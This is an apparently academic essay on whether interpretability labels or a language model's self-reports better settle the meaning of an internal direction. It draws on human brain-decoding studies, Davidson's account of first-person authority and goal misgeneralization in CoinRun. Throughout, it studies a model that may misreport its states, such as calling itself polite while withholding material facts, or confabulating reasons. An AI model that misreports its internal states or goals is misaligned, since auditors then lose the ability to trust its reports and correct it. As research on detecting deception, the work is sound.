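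Asking for a rating shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to its reading at the same point after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous reply had an equally large effect. This suggests that part of the shift comes from being asked for a number rather than from being asked about feelings. It also makes the probes harder to interpret, since it would be strange if a question about length changed a model's wellbeing that much.

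Steering a model along one of these directions usually changed its rating as expected, so the ratings draw on information that the probes read. That counts against the explanations that the model doesn't use this information or has no access to it. But the ratings weren't specific. A rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the probes for the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations. The ratings also changed little when the researchers asked about the user's state instead of the model's. A model's rating of its own happiness may therefore reflect a general impression of the conversation.

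The disputed direction might likewise be strongly active while the model writes its answer but not when it replies to an auditor. A report of politeness could then be a fair description of the model's state during the reply. Recording the activations before and after the auditor's question would show whether the state had changed, but the auditor would still have no report about the earlier state.

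## Brain decoding and subjective report in human studies

Neuroscientists compared recordings of internal activity with self-reports long before anyone could do so with a language model. In a typical study, a person in a scanner reports what they see, feel or have decided, and researchers use a classifier to predict the same thing from their brain activity. When the two disagree, it helps to know what the researchers trained the classifier to predict.

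### How a brain decoder is trained

A brain decoder is a classifier that predicts something about a person from recorded brain activity, much as a probe predicts something from a model's activations. The studies below mostly used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often 3 millimetres across, and produces a number for each one every second or two. The signal is blurred because each voxel contains a huge number of neurons, and delayed because blood oxygen changes after the neurons fire.

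Researchers record activity under two or more conditions, label each recording, fit the classifier to some of the recordings and test it on the rest. Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, treated each recording as a vector x of activity in up to 100 voxels. From the training recordings they calculated the average vector x̄ᵢ for each condition i. They then assigned each new recording to the condition with the smallest value of

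Dᵢ = (x − x̄ᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄ᵢ)

The matrix S describes how the voxels vary within a condition. The distance Dᵢ gives less weight to differences in noisy voxels.

The labels can come from the stimulus, as when Kamitani and Tong (2005) decoded which of eight orientations a person was looking at. They can also come from an instruction. Kamitani and Tong showed people two overlapping sets of stripes and told them to attend to one, and activity in the visual cortex shifted towards the orientation of that set. Labelling that orientation as the attended one assumes that people followed the instruction.

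In *Towards a Physiology-Based Measure of Pain*, Brown, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011) note that pain often occurs without visible injury, which is why self-report has long been the gold standard for measuring it. They trained a classifier to distinguish painful from non-painful heat. According to the review *Neuroimaging-based biomarkers for pain*, the classifier was 86.6% accurate in cross-validation but 74.6% accurate on a separate test sample.

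A different source of labels can produce a different decoder. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) reports that existing pain decoders could not predict people's facial expressions during painful heat. A new decoder trained on the expressions had little or no overlap with the old ones, though "pain decoder" would be a reasonable name for either kind.

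### Orientations that people could not see

In Haynes and Rees's first experiment, four people looked at clearly visible stripes tilted 45 degrees to the left or right. The decoder identified the tilt from a single recording of activity in the primary visual cortex about 80% of the time. In the second experiment, the stripes appeared for only 17 milliseconds, between much longer flashes of a masking pattern. This cycle repeated for 15 seconds, and the participants then had to say which way the stripes had tilted. They were right 50.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing, while the decoder was right about 57% of the time.

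If a decoder identifies the tilt in a fraction p of recordings and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is p + ½(1 − p). An accuracy of 80% then means that p is 0.60, and an accuracy of 57% means that p is only 0.14, so the masked stripes apparently left a much weaker trace. But each of the four participants made about 90 guesses, so if they had matched the decoder's 57%, it would probably have been noticeable.

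The labels came from the screen, so the researchers did not need the participants to tell them which way the stripes tilted. The participants did not say anything false about their experience either, since they did not see the tilt. Haynes and Rees conclude that orientation-specific activity in the primary visual cortex is not sufficient for awareness. The rest of the brain may also never have used this activity. Haynes and Rees could not reliably decode the invisible stripes from the next two visual areas, although they caution that those areas might still respond weakly. However, earlier studies had found that stripes too fine to see can affect how people perceive later ones, so the brain seems to use some information about orientation that people cannot report.

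### Choices decoded before people report deciding

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of letters that changed every half second and to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. After each press, participants picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. In about 90% of trials, they chose a letter shown in the last second before the press.

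The researchers then looked for earlier activity that predicted which button a person would press. In the 12 people they analysed, they found it in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, 7 seconds before the reported decision. Because the fMRI signal lags behind the activity of neurons, the interval may have been as long as 10 seconds. The predictions were only slightly better than chance; *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (2013) puts their accuracy at 55% to 60%.

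The decoder was trained on button presses, which can be recorded without asking participants anything, but the time of the decision came entirely from participants' reports. People can easily misjudge when they made a decision by a fraction of a second, but an error of 7 seconds would be remarkable. The instructions are a more serious concern because they told participants not to plan ahead. Someone who had been leaning towards the left button for several seconds therefore had a reason to report only the final moment. Soon and colleagues argue that an early conscious choice would have produced early activity in the motor cortex, which they did not find. This makes an early firm decision unlikely, but a slight leaning would be enough for the decoder to reach 60% accuracy.

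Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, raised a different objection, that people are bad at choosing randomly. In their example from a similar task, a person chooses to add (A) or subtract (S) and produces the sequence S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S. Each letter appears five times, but S follows A in three cases out of five, and A follows S in three out of four. Someone who guessed the first choice and used this pattern to predict each later choice from the one before would be right 65% of the time on average. When Lages and Jaworska repeated the button task without a scanner, a person's last choice predicted the next with 64.1% accuracy. The brain decoder might therefore have been detecting a lingering trace of the previous choice.

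Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, accept that earlier choices predict later ones about this well, but argue that such a trace would have to be extremely clear to explain their results. Suppose the last choice predicts the next with 64% accuracy, and the decoder identifies the last choice with accuracy q. It then predicts the next choice with accuracy

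0.64q + 0.36(1 − q)

For this to reach 60%, q would have to be about 0.86. When the researchers shifted the labels by one trial to decode the previous choice from the same activity, they found no significant information about it.

This is a good reply to the simple version of the objection. But Soon and colleagues agree that the activity must depend in some way on earlier events, and it might still reflect a bias that develops between trials and makes one button more likely. In that case, "decision" would be the wrong label for what the decoder detects. In a 2008 press release on idw, a German science news service, the researchers said they did not know where the brain makes the final decision or whether a person could still reverse it.

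### Pain signatures and pain ratings

In 2013, Wager and colleagues introduced the Neurologic Pain Signature, a decoder trained on people's ratings of painful heat. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* summarises its results. Across four studies, the signature distinguished pain from harmless warmth, from the anticipation or memory of pain, and from distressing images related to social rejection in 90% to 100% of participants. Its response tracked people's ratings more closely than it tracked the heat itself, and an opioid painkiller substantially reduced that response.

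Placebos affect the signature much less than they affect ratings. Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024), in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, analysed scans from 392 people. They put the same cream on two patches of each person's skin, but described it as an effective painkiller on one and as having no effect on the other. To strengthen the expectation of relief, they secretly applied milder heat to the "painkiller" patch before the scan.

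During the scan, both patches received the same levels of heat. The placebo lowered ratings by 0.53 standard deviations but lowered the signature by only 0.04, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect on the signature by 23 to 1. The results were similar for painful pressure, even though the researchers had built up the expectation using only heat.

Perhaps the participants felt just as much pain and gave the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers think the signature measures only part of what makes up pain, the part closest to the body's response to harmful stimuli. In support of this view, the placebo did reduce the response of a second decoder, which was trained to predict whatever in the ratings neither the stimulus nor the first signature could explain. This does not completely rule out a change in how people answered, because a decoder trained on ratings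 might also learn rating habits. The result also does not seem to hold everywhere. *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* found that placebos reduced neither signature in two trials with osteoarthritis patients.

How people came to expect relief may affect whether the first signature follows their ratings. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates* (Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) combined data from 409 participants in 16 placebo studies. In some studies, the researchers only told people to expect relief, while in others they also gave them misleading experiences of it, as Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues did. Greater reported relief was more closely linked to a lower signature when studies included these experiences.

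A decoder that works well within each person may also fail when used to compare people. Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, applied heat of 48 °C to 101 people, whose ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10 on a ten-point scale. Every participant's brain activity showed the signature, but its strength was unrelated to the ratings, with a correlation of 0.002.

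Hoeppli and colleagues favored the ratings. The least sensitive group also needed a larger rise in temperature above 43 °C before their ratings reliably changed, as we would expect if they really felt less. In *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) later did find replicable correlations between brain responses and pain sensitivity in six datasets totaling 1,046 participants, so brain responses probably do carry some information about these differences. Even so, if a decoder trained on other people's ratings disagrees with one patient, that patient may just be unusual.

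The word "pain" may also be too narrow for some of the activity that researchers record. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018) reports that painless touches and sounds produce very similar responses to those produced by painful stimuli when they grab attention equally.

### When people's reports are wrong

The best-known evidence against self-reports concerns the reasons people give for what they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

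Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour using theories about what usually causes such behaviour. As evidence, they cited experiments in which outsiders who had only read about a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Song and colleagues later made a similar comparison between language models.

In experiments on choice blindness, people defend choices they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some of their explanations mentioned details that appeared only in the rejected photograph. Claude similarly made up a reason for the word "bread", which Lindsey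 had put into its reply.

These results mainly cast doubt on people's reports of causes. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can know what they are feeling and what they are attending to, so someone can be right about being in pain and wrong about what made it worse. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) likewise hold that human introspection is genuine but largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. Choice blindness could also be partly a failure to remember the chosen face. A model's report of politeness might be a claim about its current state or about why it wrote a certain answer, and the human evidence gives more reason to doubt the second kind of claim.

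### Whether the brain uses what a decoder reads

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that a classifier can use any difference in the recordings that helps to predict the labels, whether or not the rest of the brain responds to it. Haynes and Rees's decoder, for instance, added up slight biases in many voxels, which are units of the scan that no part of the brain uses.

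Many decoders are linear, meaning they only compute a weighted sum of their inputs. Neurons can do something similar, so another brain area could presumably use whatever information a linear decoder can read. We would need further evidence to show that the brain does use it, just as we would for a probe of a language model.

A better reply connects the decoded activity with behaviour. In 2007, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher asked people to judge the shapes of objects and found information about shape in both an early and a later visual area. The patterns in the later area, but not the early one, were clearer when people answered correctly, which suggests that people relied on the later area for their answers. Ritchie and colleagues favour tests of this general kind. But these tests are correlational, and something like alertness might improve both the pattern and the answer. Changing the pattern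 itself would be more convincing, but nobody can yet rewrite a chosen pattern of activity across a person's visual cortex.

### Measuring experience without asking

When people are asked what they see, they have to judge it, remember it and press a button, and some of the brain activity a decoder reads might come from this extra work. In a no-report paradigm, researchers first find a signal that matches people's reports, such as an eye movement. They then use the signal to infer what people are experiencing when they aren't asked to report.

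Frässle and colleagues (2014) showed people stripes that moved in one direction for the left eye and the opposite direction for the right. People in this situation see one set for a few seconds and then the other, and their eyes tend to follow the set they are seeing. When participants reported the switches, activity in frontal brain areas accompanied the switches. When participants only watched and the researchers inferred the switches from their eye movements, the frontal activity was absent, but activity further back in the brain remained. The frontal activity therefore seemed to come from reporting the switches rather than from seeing them.

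Ned Block has objected that people may still think about what they see when nobody asks them to report it, so removing the button press may not remove all of the extra thought. The eye movements are also trustworthy only because they matched people's reports, so they could reveal an occasional careless report but could hardly show that people are generally wrong about which stripes they see.

Some researchers look for a sign of awareness that depends less on matching individual reports. According to Dehaene and Naccache, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness can produce a strong, widespread response on some trials and a weak one on others, with little in between. Sergent and colleagues (2021) describe this pattern as a signature of conscious processing that is independent of report. But researchers presumably still connect it with awareness partly because of what people say in other experiments.

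### The global workspace and the J-space

The theory of the global neuronal workspace, which Dehaene and Naccache helped develop, holds that most processing in the brain is unconscious, and that information becomes conscious when a network with limited capacity makes it available to many other processes at once. Speech is one of these processes, so people can normally report what is in the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues started from this idea when they looked for the J-space, the part of an activation that a model is ready to put into words.

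In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment that they say "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for that language's word for "hello", it answered "Bonjour". But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

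Similarly, some visual illusions change how large an object looks to people without necessarily affecting how they reach for it. In the experiment with Claude, the report accurately reflected one part of the activation, but whatever kept the text in Spanish was presumably in another part. A probe of that other part could correctly detect "Spanish" while the model reported "French".

A model may also not mention something in its J-space. When researchers gave Claude fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared there, although Claude did not necessarily write them. An auditor who relied only on unprompted statements could miss a state that the model would report if asked.

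Dehaene and Naccache also list limits to the parallel. Loops of connections keep activity going in the brain's workspace, while a transformer passes each token through its layers only once. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of earlier conversations. The J-space at first seemed to hold about 25 concepts at a time, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. Later analysis suggested that the 25 concepts amounted to around six coherent ideas.

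They wrote the commentary in discussion with the Anthropic team, and the theory it supports is largely their own, so they are not neutral judges. They also believe that being conscious of something is "nothing more" than its entry into the workspace, a view many philosophers reject. The comparison between what people and models can report does not depend on that claim.

### Comparing people with language models

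In human studies, researchers usually calibrate the decoder against reports. Pain researchers collect ratings and train a classifier to match them, and researchers rely on eye movements only after checking that they match reports. With language models, researchers often calibrate the reports against external labels instead, as when they train many verbalizers or score Lindsey's injection trials. If an injected vector labelled "deception" actually represented politeness, a model that reported politeness would be marked wrong.

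Gurnee and colleagues' lens is a partial exception, because they could use it to read the J-space when the model was not answering questions about itself. This resembles a no-report paradigm, except that they calibrated the lens on the model's words in general rather than on reports known to be accurate.

We have reasons besides brain decoding to trust human pain ratings. The ratings rise with the temperature of a heat stimulus and fall with effective painkillers, and children learn the word "pain" in situations where adults can often see what hurt them. A language model learned the word only from text, so it can describe pain convincingly whether or not it has any state like the ones people describe.

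Experiments on models have other advantages. Researchers can record every activation instead of averages over voxels, and they can run the same conversation twice and ask about the model's state in only one of the runs. To test an objection like the one against Soon and colleagues, they could remove an early signal and see whether the model's choice changed. Drugs such as opioids are a much cruder intervention because they affect many parts of the brain at once.

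However, a complete record of a model's activations does not include labels. Haynes and Rees could check the tilt of the stripes on their screen, and pain researchers could at least begin by asking people how much pain they felt. Researchers studying the "deception" direction have passages that they or others marked as deceptive. They also have the model's own reports, but they do not yet know whether to trust them.

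## Whether the label or the report has the better claim

We usually take people's word for what they believe. If models deserved the same trust, the model's answer, "politeness", would settle what the disputed direction means, whatever the researchers had called it. But the researchers can see what activates the direction and the model can't, so someone could argue just as confidently that their label, "deception", settles it. A more cautious view is that the label and the report are both fallible evidence of the direction's meaning, which something else determines. Interpretationists hold that the meaning is whatever the best overall interpretation of the model's behaviour, internal workings and reports assigns to the direction.

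### Davidson's argument for the speaker

Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, asks why we presume that people are right about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, but not about other people's. He rejects the answer that people have a special way of looking into their own minds, because it doesn't explain why we should see any better when we look inwards. The fact that people usually state their beliefs without consulting evidence doesn't explain the presumption either, since claims made without evidence are not generally more reliable.

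Davidson's own explanation starts from what words mean. Suppose he says, "Wagner died happy," and both he and his listener know that he holds the sentence true and knows what it means. He then knows what he believes, but the listener may not, because she still has to work out what he meant.

Davidson explains why we can assume that a speaker generally knows what he means. He imagines two people with unrelated languages who are alone together and have to learn to communicate. The best the speaker can do is apply a limited stock of sounds consistently to things the listener can also see. She can't interpret him unless he is consistent, and her only evidence for what his words mean is the pattern of his use, so it makes no sense to wonder whether he generally gets them wrong. He can still make occasional mistakes, and other people's evidence can overturn what he says about his own beliefs.

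This doesn't allow speakers to mean whatever they like. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Davidson gives the example of Archie Bunker, a television character who wants a few laughs "to break up the monogamy". We know he means monotony because the words sound alike and the sentence is otherwise absurd. Davidson agrees with Keith Donnellan that a speaker can't intend a word to mean something without expecting the audience to understand it that way.

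People have little trouble interpreting how chatbots use "polite", so perhaps chatbots generally mean what we take them to mean. (Davidson might not have accepted even this. He thought that language depends on two creatures responding to each other and to the same things around them, and a text-only model shares little with its user except the text.) But Davidson's explanation assumes that the speaker holds the sentence true, which is one of the things researchers doubt when they suspect a model of deception.

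Even a model that reports sincerely would have authority only about its own beliefs. Davidson considers someone who claims to have noticed that the house is on fire. The speaker has special authority about whether he believes this, but none about whether there is a fire. Similarly, a model that sincerely says a direction represents politeness might have special authority about whether it believes this, but not about what the direction represents.

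This limit applies to people too. Davidson's account covers only attitudes to propositions, such as belief and intention, and he doesn't extend it even to pain. Nobody has special authority about which tilt a patch of their visual cortex represents. People never make introspective reports about single neurons, so trusting such reports from models wouldn't extend any established practice.

### The report as part of the state's role

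Theories that explain a state's content by its role provide another argument for the report. If the direction leads the model to say "politeness", that effect is part of the case for calling it a politeness state.

But the report is only a small part of the direction's effects. If the direction mostly helps keep material facts out of the model's answers, its effect on the answer to one rarely asked question shouldn't outweigh that. And if the model would still say "politeness" with the direction switched off, the report probably isn't one of the direction's effects.

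*Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) uses a stricter account of role from Dretske's later work. On this account, a state represents a feature of the world if it reliably indicates that feature and the system came to use the state for that reason. For example, a creature might have a brain state that indicates fruit overhead and causes it to raise an arm. If the state keeps causing that movement because the movement gets the creature fed, the state represents fruit.

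On this account, reports help give a direction its content only if training kept the direction partly because it led to correct reports. That seems unlikely for most features, since a model can learn them from predicting text, long before anyone asks about its internal states. It is more plausible when developers train the reports directly, for example by rewarding a model for saying "I'm not sure" when it is likely to be wrong. Training might then cause a state that indicates likely error to produce those words. The reports would help make that state about uncertainty, though individual reports could still be false.

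### Whether models have the necessary access

People who trust a model's reports about its internal states probably do so because they suppose the model can somehow detect those states, not because of either of these arguments. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, offer a "lightweight" definition of this ability. A report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. The definition doesn't require privileged access.

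The definition excludes some reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it, Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. They think this account most likely imitated what human writers say. But they accept a correct estimate of the model's temperature (its randomness setting) as a minimal case of introspection, because the model inferred the temperature from the style of its writing, which the temperature had influenced.

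*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that a correct report of one's own state need not be introspective. Suppose an experimenter measures a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever without having introspected. The paper requires introspection to be more reliable than any method that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. A model's estimates of its own sampling temperature fail this test, because other models can make them just as well from the same text.

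It is unclear how to apply this definition to features. Once researchers have found a direction, they can measure its activity with a dot product. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, this takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,095 additions, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations to produce one token. Unless the computation used to find the direction also counts, or knowing the direction is special knowledge, the model would have to be more reliable than a probe that uses very little computation. Even then, it would have shown only that it could tell how active the direction was, not that it knew what the direction was about. Song and colleagues also suggest that the definition could exclude "low level" states, such as the value of one neuron, and this might rule out many features.

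Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, has more basic objections to the lightweight account. She argues that language models have no persistent subject that could introspect, since only a written record, which the model reads at each step, continues through a conversation. She also argues that introspection shouldn't leave room for a mistake about whose state it is. Someone can be wrong about whether they are hungry, but if they feel hungry, it would be odd to ask whether the hungry person is somebody else. But a model that estimates temperature from a paragraph about elephants could do the same with anyone's paragraph. Finally, she argues that the account makes introspection far too common, because even a smart heating system monitors its own states and sends reports to its owner's phone.

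The lack of a persistent subject seems to matter least when choosing between a label and a report. A thermometer's readings are useful even though it has no self. Mistakes about whose state a report describes are a more practical problem. Concept injection avoids the version of this problem in Zakharova's example, but in Lederman and Mahowald's study Qwen often attributed injections to another model just as readily as to itself. A model that can't tell whose state it is describing might describe the deception in a story it is reading as its own.

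None of this directly affects Davidson's argument, which doesn't require special access. But it doesn't extend to features, and a report about a feature is good evidence only if the report depends on the feature in some way.

### The case for the label

Externalism is the main reason to favor the label over the report. If a state's content depends partly on its causes, its history or the surrounding world, the model can't discover that content by examining itself alone. A speaker on Twin Earth can't tell by introspection that the liquid called "water" there isn't H₂O, but an outside investigator could find out.

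Davidson accepts that external factors help fix what people think, but denies that this undermines their authority about their own thoughts. Oscar can correctly say that his word "water" applies to water without knowing any chemistry, because he uses that same word to say what it applies to. Burge's account of self-knowledge also preserves this authority, but only for thoughts that someone is currently and consciously thinking. *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority* points out that, on such accounts, externalism would threaten authority only if it undermined our entitlement to assume that people can do things like quote their own words or think their own thoughts.

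This defence covers a model's report only when the model expresses a thought and then reports it using the same concept. A model that classifies one of its directions as "politeness" is applying a separate concept to the direction, and that concept might not fit. Similarly, Oscar would have no special authority about which of his neurons was about water.

Externalism weakens reports about features, but researchers see only a sample of the relations that could fix a feature's content, so their label may still be wrong. Grzankowski imagines two models for mortgage decisions, neither of which has approved any Hispanic American applicants. The first represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it. The second responds to a strange, financially irrelevant property that coincides perfectly with being Hispanic American. Grzankowski would shut down both models, but says that only the first implements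 bigotry. If researchers labelled the relevant feature in each model from the applicants who activated it, they would give both features the same label.

Researchers also choose the vocabulary of the labels. In the Othello experiments, they first trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. According to Grzankowski, linear probes, the simplest kind, didn't work for this, and the researchers had to use more complicated ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that linear probes did work if the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was. "Black" and "white" described the board accurately, but the model seemed to encode it in different terms. Labels such as "deception" and "politeness" might also be accurate without matching how a model encodes what they describe.

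### Looking inside without trusting the label

Grzankowski mainly argues that outputs alone can't show how a model produced them. He criticises Bubeck and colleagues, who concluded from GPT-4's answers to a wide range of problems that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes an intelligence test, we already have reasons to think the child's brain works much like an adult's. We have no such background knowledge about language models, so the same result is weaker evidence.

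A system can also get the right answer by an unexpected method. Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, was responding to people's unintentional cues. Grzankowski gives a language-model example, using a task that Munigety also studied in GPT-2 small. If a sentence mentions John and Mary and then says that John gave something to someone, the model should supply "Mary" as the recipient. Wang and colleagues found a circuit that identifies the names, removes any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. This method works without any information about what giving involves.

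Self-reports are outputs too, so "I am being polite" might come from the relevant state or from the model's habit of describing itself that way. But a label written by a language model that has seen only a few passages is no better grounded in how the feature works. Grzankowski's argument supports a label when researchers have tested what the rest of the network does with the feature. It also supports a report when they have traced a path from the state to the report, as Zou and colleagues partly did for injected concepts.

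### Treating both as evidence

If neither the label nor the report has authority, we can compare them as evidence by asking how often we would get the same label or the same report if it were wrong.

Suppose that "deception" and "politeness" are the only possibilities and initially seem equally likely. The labeller writes "deception" for 60% of deception features and 20% of politeness features, so this label favours deception by 0.60/0.20 = 3. The model reports "politeness" for 90% of its politeness states but also for 75% of its deception states. Its report therefore favours politeness by only 0.90/0.75 = 1.2. If the two sources make their errors independently, the odds in favour of deception are

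3 / 1.2 = 2.5 to 1

which is a probability of about 71%. With a careless labeller and a more discriminating model, the calculation could easily favour politeness instead.

These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate because researchers need cases where they already know what a state is about, such as the position of an Othello board. They can't assume that the same rates apply to deception. They also need a theory of content to specify what the label and the report are evidence for.

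### Interpretationism

Interpretationism is one such theory. On Davidson's version, a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe two principles that guide the interpreter. The principle of correspondence ties interpretation to the external world, and the principle of coherence requires the speaker's attitudes to fit together rationally. The two can conflict, because sometimes the only way to make sense of a speaker is to attribute a false belief to them.

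A model might similarly say it is being polite while repeatedly leaving out important facts. If it leaves them out only when they would change the user's decision, it makes more sense to treat the report as false than to accept it and treat the omissions as accidents.

Davidson's interpreter has less evidence than an interpretability researcher. Kirk Ludwig emphasises that the interpreter has only behavioural evidence and can't even draw on general knowledge of what type of psychology the speaker has. This seems too restrictive for machines. Grzankowski discusses Ned Block's imaginary computer that stores every sensible reply to every possible conversation. Its behaviour might lead us to credit it with many beliefs, but inside we would find only an enormous list. An interpretationist about models should therefore count internal evidence too, without assuming that it always outweighs behaviour.

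A common worry is that this makes content depend on the interpreter. Smith writes in *First-Person Constraints on Meaning* that, on Davidson's account, the speaker's language as the theory describes it is "the product of radical interpretation not the object of it". That would be unacceptable if two auditors with different interests could disagree about whether a model was deceiving them and both be right. The usual reply is that content depends on the best possible interpretation of all the evidence, whoever does the interpreting. Davidson allows for several equally good interpretations, but compares them to measuring the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. The labels "deception" and "politeness" can't both be right in that way, because they lead us to expect different behaviour.

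Now suppose that when researchers strengthen the direction, the model agrees with the user more often, whether the user is right or wrong. The model does not become more deceptive or more polite, and it sometimes agrees quite rudely. The four views lead to different interpretations of this result.

| View | What the direction is about |
|---|---|
| The report has authority | Politeness, despite the steering result |
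| The label has authority | Deception, despite the steering result |
| Both are fallible evidence | Probably neither, and perhaps agreement with the user |
| Interpretationism | Agreement with the user, if that makes the best sense of all the evidence |

Giving authority to either the label or the report means keeping a description that failed when researchers tested it, which seems a good reason to give authority to neither. People who hold either of the remaining two views would run much the same experiments, since both would need to test whether "agreement with the user" still fits in other situations.

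Suppose that after every experiment has been done, "agreeing with the user" and "avoiding an argument" explain the effects of a model's internal state equally well. Someone who thinks training history fixes content can say one of them is still the right description, even if the training records are lost. An interpretationist would say there is no further fact to discover.

### Concepts, beliefs and goals

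For concepts, I think a label that has passed intervention tests usually has a better claim than a model's report. In the evidence so far, models have often misnamed even the states they detected. I favor the label for that reason, not because researchers have special authority. If a model reliably described states whose content researchers could check, its reports about other, similar states would deserve more weight.

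Davidson's argument is more relevant to beliefs. Suppose a model says a patient should take the lower dose of a drug, recommends the lower dose in related cases and gives reasons that fit. The best interpretation would almost certainly be that the model believes the lower dose is right. It would be strange to credit the model with a system of beliefs while supposing it generally misstates them. A strongly active feature labelled "higher dose" wouldn't show that the model believed otherwise, since it might be representing the higher dose to reject it.

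The case for trusting reports is weaker when they are about goals, even when people make them. Davidson points out that whether someone intends to lock a door by turning a key depends partly on what caused him to want to turn it, and that speakers have less direct authority about such causes. *First-Person Knowledge and Authority* adds that a person may not be conscious of a disposition, in which case someone else may be better placed to identify it. A goal that affects a model's choices only in certain circumstances would be a disposition of this kind.

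Developers may also have trained the model to describe its goals in approved terms. If those descriptions fit its choices badly, an interpreter might do best to treat them as a learned way of talking and infer the goals from the choices. Davidson's argument wouldn't count against this, because a speaker can know what his words mean and still lie.

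## Whether a trained goal has a settled content before conditions change

Choices are evidence of a goal only if a different goal would have led to different choices, and during training, different goals often lead to the same choices. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses to explain how a system can learn the wrong goal.

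### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward is for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't do well by memorising a few of them.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places and ran the agents without further training. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

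Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. Under distribution shift, the agent keeps the abilities it learned in training but uses them in a way that suits a different goal from the rewarded one. If the agent got stuck or ran into enemies, that would instead be a capability failure.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small advantage could have come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

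Varying the coin's position during training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it in the tests. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere. But in a similar game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. It is hard to say in advance how much variation is enough.

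### The problem stated exactly

Let C(τ) be the reward an agent would get in episode τ for reaching the coin, and E(τ) the reward it would get for reaching the right end. Suppose that in every possible training episode

C(τ) = E(τ)

The training algorithm receives only the reward value. If two developers started with the same random weights and used the same levels, with the coin always at the right end, they would therefore finish with identical networks even if one rewarded reaching the coin and the other rewarded reaching the right end.

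Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a broader version of the problem called goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviors are best for both in every training condition. They prove that if a training method does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in such an environment over the others, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

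Watching the agent in training doesn't help either. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that "reach the coin" is four times as likely to be the goal as "reach the right end". If both goals make the observed episodes equally probable, then after a million episodes the odds are still

4 × 1 = 4 to 1

Interpretability labels have the same weakness. A feature active near the coin is also active near the right end of the level, so the labels "coin" and "end of level" would get identical scores on these episodes.

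The agent's goal could still be definite even though the training episodes are ambiguous. The trained network has definite weights, and it will do something definite when the coin moves. The ambiguity of the episodes shows only that if anything settles the goal's content, it isn't the rewards.

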